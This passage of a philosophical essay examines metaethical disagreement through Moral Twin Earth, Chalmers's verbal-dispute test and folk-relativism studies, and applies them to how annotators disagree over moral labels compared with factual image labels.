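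On this account, the two sides disagree about which concept they *should* use, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same puzzle may arise for "should". If people on the two planets also use that word differently, calling the dispute a negotiation only moves the problem to "should". Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that the most basic words of this sort are the hardest for their analysis.

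David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a test for whether a disagreement is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet can describe its size and orbit instead, and may find they agree on everything. People who argue about whether Secretariat was an athlete may still disagree about who deserves an honour. If the Earthling and the Twin Earthling give up "right" and "wrong", they may still disagree about whether to tell the lie. They can give up "should" too, but then they can express the disagreement only by making incompatible plans.

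*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument, that the underlying problem in such cases is about action, not truth or reference. Two communities could each speak truly in their own terms and still have to settle what to do. This remaining disagreement about action is the best candidate for a difference in kind between moral labels and other labels. Annotators can agree on all the facts and on each other's definitions and still be unable to act together, whereas nobody has this kind of disagreement about a sharp photograph of a cat.

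But moral labels aren't the only ones that leave open the question of what to do after the facts are settled, and not all of them do. The question also remains in the non-moral disputes over Secretariat's honours, spicy food and whether it was unwise to read a message on someone else's phone. It doesn't remain when annotators dispute a moral label only because they disagree about what happened.

### What people think they are disagreeing about

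Several of these arguments assume that ordinary people treat moral disputes as having one right answer. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested this in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). They gave participants statements about scientific facts, morality, social conventions and taste, and asked how far they agreed with each and whether it was true, false or an opinion. After learning that someone else disagreed, participants said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

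On average, participants treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and as clearly more objective than statements about conventions and tastes. But this varied a great deal between moral statements. Participants were much more likely to treat the wrongness of robbery or of shooting into a crowd as a matter of truth than the permissibility of abortion or assisted death, even when they held firm views on both.

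One possible explanation is that "opinion" has two meanings. A participant may use it to mean that a claim can't be true or false, or only that people dispute it. In Goodwin and Darley's later experiments, reported in *Why Are Some Moral Beliefs Perceived to Be More Objective Than Others?* (2012), participants regarded a moral belief as more objective when they believed that more people shared it. They seem to have inferred the nature of the disagreement from its amount, an inference that a comparison of labels has to avoid. A participant who answers "opinion" about abortion may therefore be reporting little more than that the issue is controversial.

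The researchers had also decided in advance which statements were moral. Jennifer Wright and colleagues (2013) let participants decide this. Participants still treated some of the issues they considered moral as objective and others as relative. Some chose the relativist answer but gave explanations that independent readers classified as objectivist. A multiple-choice question may therefore understate how objective people think morality is.

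Other work suggests that studies can overstate how many people are moral objectivists. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) explained the options more carefully, and most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Because results depend so much on wording, nobody can say with confidence what share of people are moral objectivists. Studies more consistently find that people's objectivism varies between issues.

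*Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, comes close to a test of Moral Twin Earth. Participants read about a shocking act, such as stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife, and imagined that two people disagreed about whether it was wrong. One was a classmate, and the other was either another classmate, a member of an isolated society with very different values, or an extraterrestrial with a completely different psychology. The more distant the second person was, the less participants agreed that at least one of the two had to be mistaken.

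These results are some evidence against a realist reading of Moral Twin Earth. If ordinary people thought that everyone was answering one question with one true answer, it shouldn't matter to them where the second person came from. The results don't contradict Horgan and Timmons, though, because one can think that two people disagree without thinking that either is mistaken, as Stevenson did. Horgan and Timmons's aliens are also much more like us than Sarkissian's.

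The important issue for a labelling study is how annotators understand the question, because they can give the same label and mean different things. An annotator who thinks that abortion is a matter of opinion may answer "wrong" and mean "wrong in my view", while another means "wrong, whatever anyone thinks". Researchers could tell these meanings apart by adding Goodwin and Darley's second question, whether someone who chose the other label must be mistaken, to a random sample of both factual and moral items.

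### Some moral labels behave like factual ones

All of this is compatible with differences among moral labels. In *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement*, van Gorkum (2020) defends the view that ordinary moral talk contains several concepts of morality. Critics had objected that people would then often talk past each other, and van Gorkum replies that the view leaves more room for genuine disagreement than these critics thought. Realists can accept variety too. Enoch describes realism as the claim that there are some objective moral truths, which allows other values to hold only locally.

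So for each moral item, we can ask how much people disagree and what they disagree about. Examples from earlier sections show that two items can match on either answer and differ on the other.

| What people differ over | Little disagreement about the label | Much disagreement about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, or where a word's boundary lies | Most photographs in CIFAR-10H | Whether a person with a parachute "is falling to safety" |
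| What to do or condemn, with the facts agreed | A broken promise that hurt a friend, which people condemn for different reasons | Which of two patients should get the only kidney |

The broken promise is the easiest case to misread, because everyone may label it "wrong" while applying two different standards. The item then looks as settled as a sharp photograph, and a machine that learned from it alone couldn't tell that the standards differed. Photographs can hide a difference in the same way, since people who use "weasel" broadly and people who use it narrowly will agree about every picture of a least weasel.

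Annotators can disagree about a moral item without holding different moral standards. If they split over the sister who read a message only because they disagree about whether she read it on purpose, a clearer description of what she did could end the disagreement, as a sharper picture could for a blurred cat. In the case of two patients who need the same kidney, no further description of the patients would end the disagreement, because the people who disagree have already read everything they consider relevant.
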